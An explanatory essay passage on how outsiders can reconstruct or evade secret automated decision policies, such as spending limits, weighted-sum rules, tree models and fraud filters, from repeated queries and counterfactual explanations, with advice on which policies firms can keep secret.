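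A common form of explanation, the counterfactual, describes the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. Otto and colleagues prove that one counterfactual can reveal an entire weighted-sum rule, however many facts the rule uses. Under such a rule, the border between "allow" and "deny" is a flat surface, and the shortest path to a flat surface meets it at a right angle. The direction of the change therefore gives the weights, and the point where it reaches the border gives the threshold.

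This result assumes that "smallest" means the shortest straight-line distance. If the explanation instead minimises the sum of the changes to each fact, it may change only one fact. An outsider then needs at most p + 1 explanations for a rule with p facts. The firm could also recommend a change slightly past the border, so that a small error doesn't reverse the verdict. This only doubles the number of questions the outsider needs.

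Khouna and colleagues used counterfactual explanations to reconstruct decision trees and random forests, which combine many trees. Their method recovered the decision rule exactly, with far fewer questions than the earlier attack by Tramèr and colleagues. They note that counterfactual explanations are a natural way to tell people refused credit what they could change, and that regulations increasingly require explanations.

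Regulated firms may also have to use the rules easiest to copy. Otto and colleagues observe that banking regulations often restrict complicated models and favour ones people can interpret, such as weighted sums. A vaguer reason, such as "the amount is too high", reveals less about the policy than an exact counterfactual, but the supplier may have to submit several more quotes before one succeeds.

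### Which policies can stay secret

A single spending limit can't stay secret from a supplier who deals with the firm regularly. The firm should set a limit it would still find acceptable if its main suppliers knew it, and have people negotiate large purchases.

A policy that uses a weighted sum of a few dozen facts is safer against a supplier who sends one invoice a month, because the supplier would need about 170 years to collect 2,050 answers, but it isn't safe against a program that can submit thousands of cases a day.

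Long lists and policies with many unrelated cases can remain mostly secret, since each verdict reveals little about the other entries or cases. But the part that matters most to the person asking may be the easiest to find. A supplier that is refused once may learn that it is on a list of 5,000 blocked companies, even though it can't reconstruct the list from that refusal.

Fraud filters have a similar weakness, because a criminal can get past one without copying it. Copying a neural network may take more than 100,000 queries, but the criminal needs only one payment to get through. Tramèr and colleagues note that evading a model is generally easier than copying it. Secrecy therefore protects a filter only if failed attempts carry a penalty, such as the firm closing the account after a few of them.

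A tax agency's rules for selecting audits are easier to keep secret, because each taxpayer gets only about one verdict a year, long after filing, and the verdict is partly random. A large accounting firm can infer more by comparing thousands of clients' returns and seeing which ones led to an audit.
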